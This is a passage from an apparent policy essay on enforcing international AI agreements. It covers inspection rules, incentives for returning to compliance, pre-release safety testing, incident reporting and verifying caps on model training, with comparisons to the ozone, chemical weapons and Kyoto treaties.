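A violator could also block inspections. The consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China do this. The chemical weapons treaty has a better rule. Any member can request an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

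The parties also have to reward a return to compliance. In 2015, Iran accepted wide-ranging inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for an end to economic sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors reported that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits at first, then began to exceed them. A government that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to cooperate. The ozone parties recommended more aid for Russia as it cooperated, but they have not yet offered North Korea a way to regain its trade by meeting an early benchmark.

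### Safety standards

An agreement on safety standards might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Help and review should come before penalties, because the tests are immature and many governments could not run them. Companies would also gain less from cheating than under a training cap, because skipping a test saves some time and money but does not necessarily produce a better model.

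Companies may refuse to let foreign officials see their models. Some chips can already run a test on a model without revealing the model to the testers or the test to the company. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think the current protections could probably be hacked, so rival governments could not yet rely on them.

Companies in a close race might skip tests regardless of the help they received. Governments could respond without an international penalty by keeping untested models out of their own markets. A company that skipped the tests would then lose customers in every country that applied the standard.

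### Incident reporting

Governments do not yet agree on what an AI incident is. The World Internet Conference cites a count, based on the OECD's incident monitor, that rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Finke cites another database that counted only 370 incidents in 2025. Most of that gap must come from different ways of counting, so penalties for failing to report incidents would make little sense until governments have a common definition.

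After that, the lightest penalties might be enough, because sending a report takes little effort. Mauritania supplied its data and Greece repaired its emissions records under Kyoto quickly when a benefit was at stake. A treaty should penalise a government for hiding an incident, not for having one. When Israel admitted its HCFC breach, explained it and returned to its limit, the other parties treated it mildly.

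A government may hide incidents that involve its military or embarrass a favoured company, though foreign victims will reveal some of them. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report any company breaches they discover. A government that reports a company is probably not involved in the breach, and one that should have known but kept quiet would look suspicious. Such a rule would have given China's government a reason to look for illegal CFC factories earlier.

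### Limits on training

The case for enforcement is strongest for a cap on training. The limit is a number, breaking it could be very profitable, and the countries most likely to break it have plenty of money and experts. Help would still matter for smaller countries that cannot track their chips, since a violator could rent computing power there or smuggle chips through them.

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can make up for missing technology, in reply to the objection that governments should not sign a cap they cannot yet verify. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and watch it through cameras do not need new devices. The problem then becomes political rather than technical, because a government can defeat the whole system by refusing inspectors. A sensible agreement would treat a refusal as a breach in itself, as the ozone treaty does with a missing report.

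The problem of punishing the United States or China remains. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some researchers consider a treaty between two countries more feasible in the short term than one with many members. Under such a treaty, either country could stop complying if the other cheated, without needing a vote. This is a strong deterrent if both can detect cheating within weeks, but if detection takes 22 months, the cheater may already have the model it wanted.
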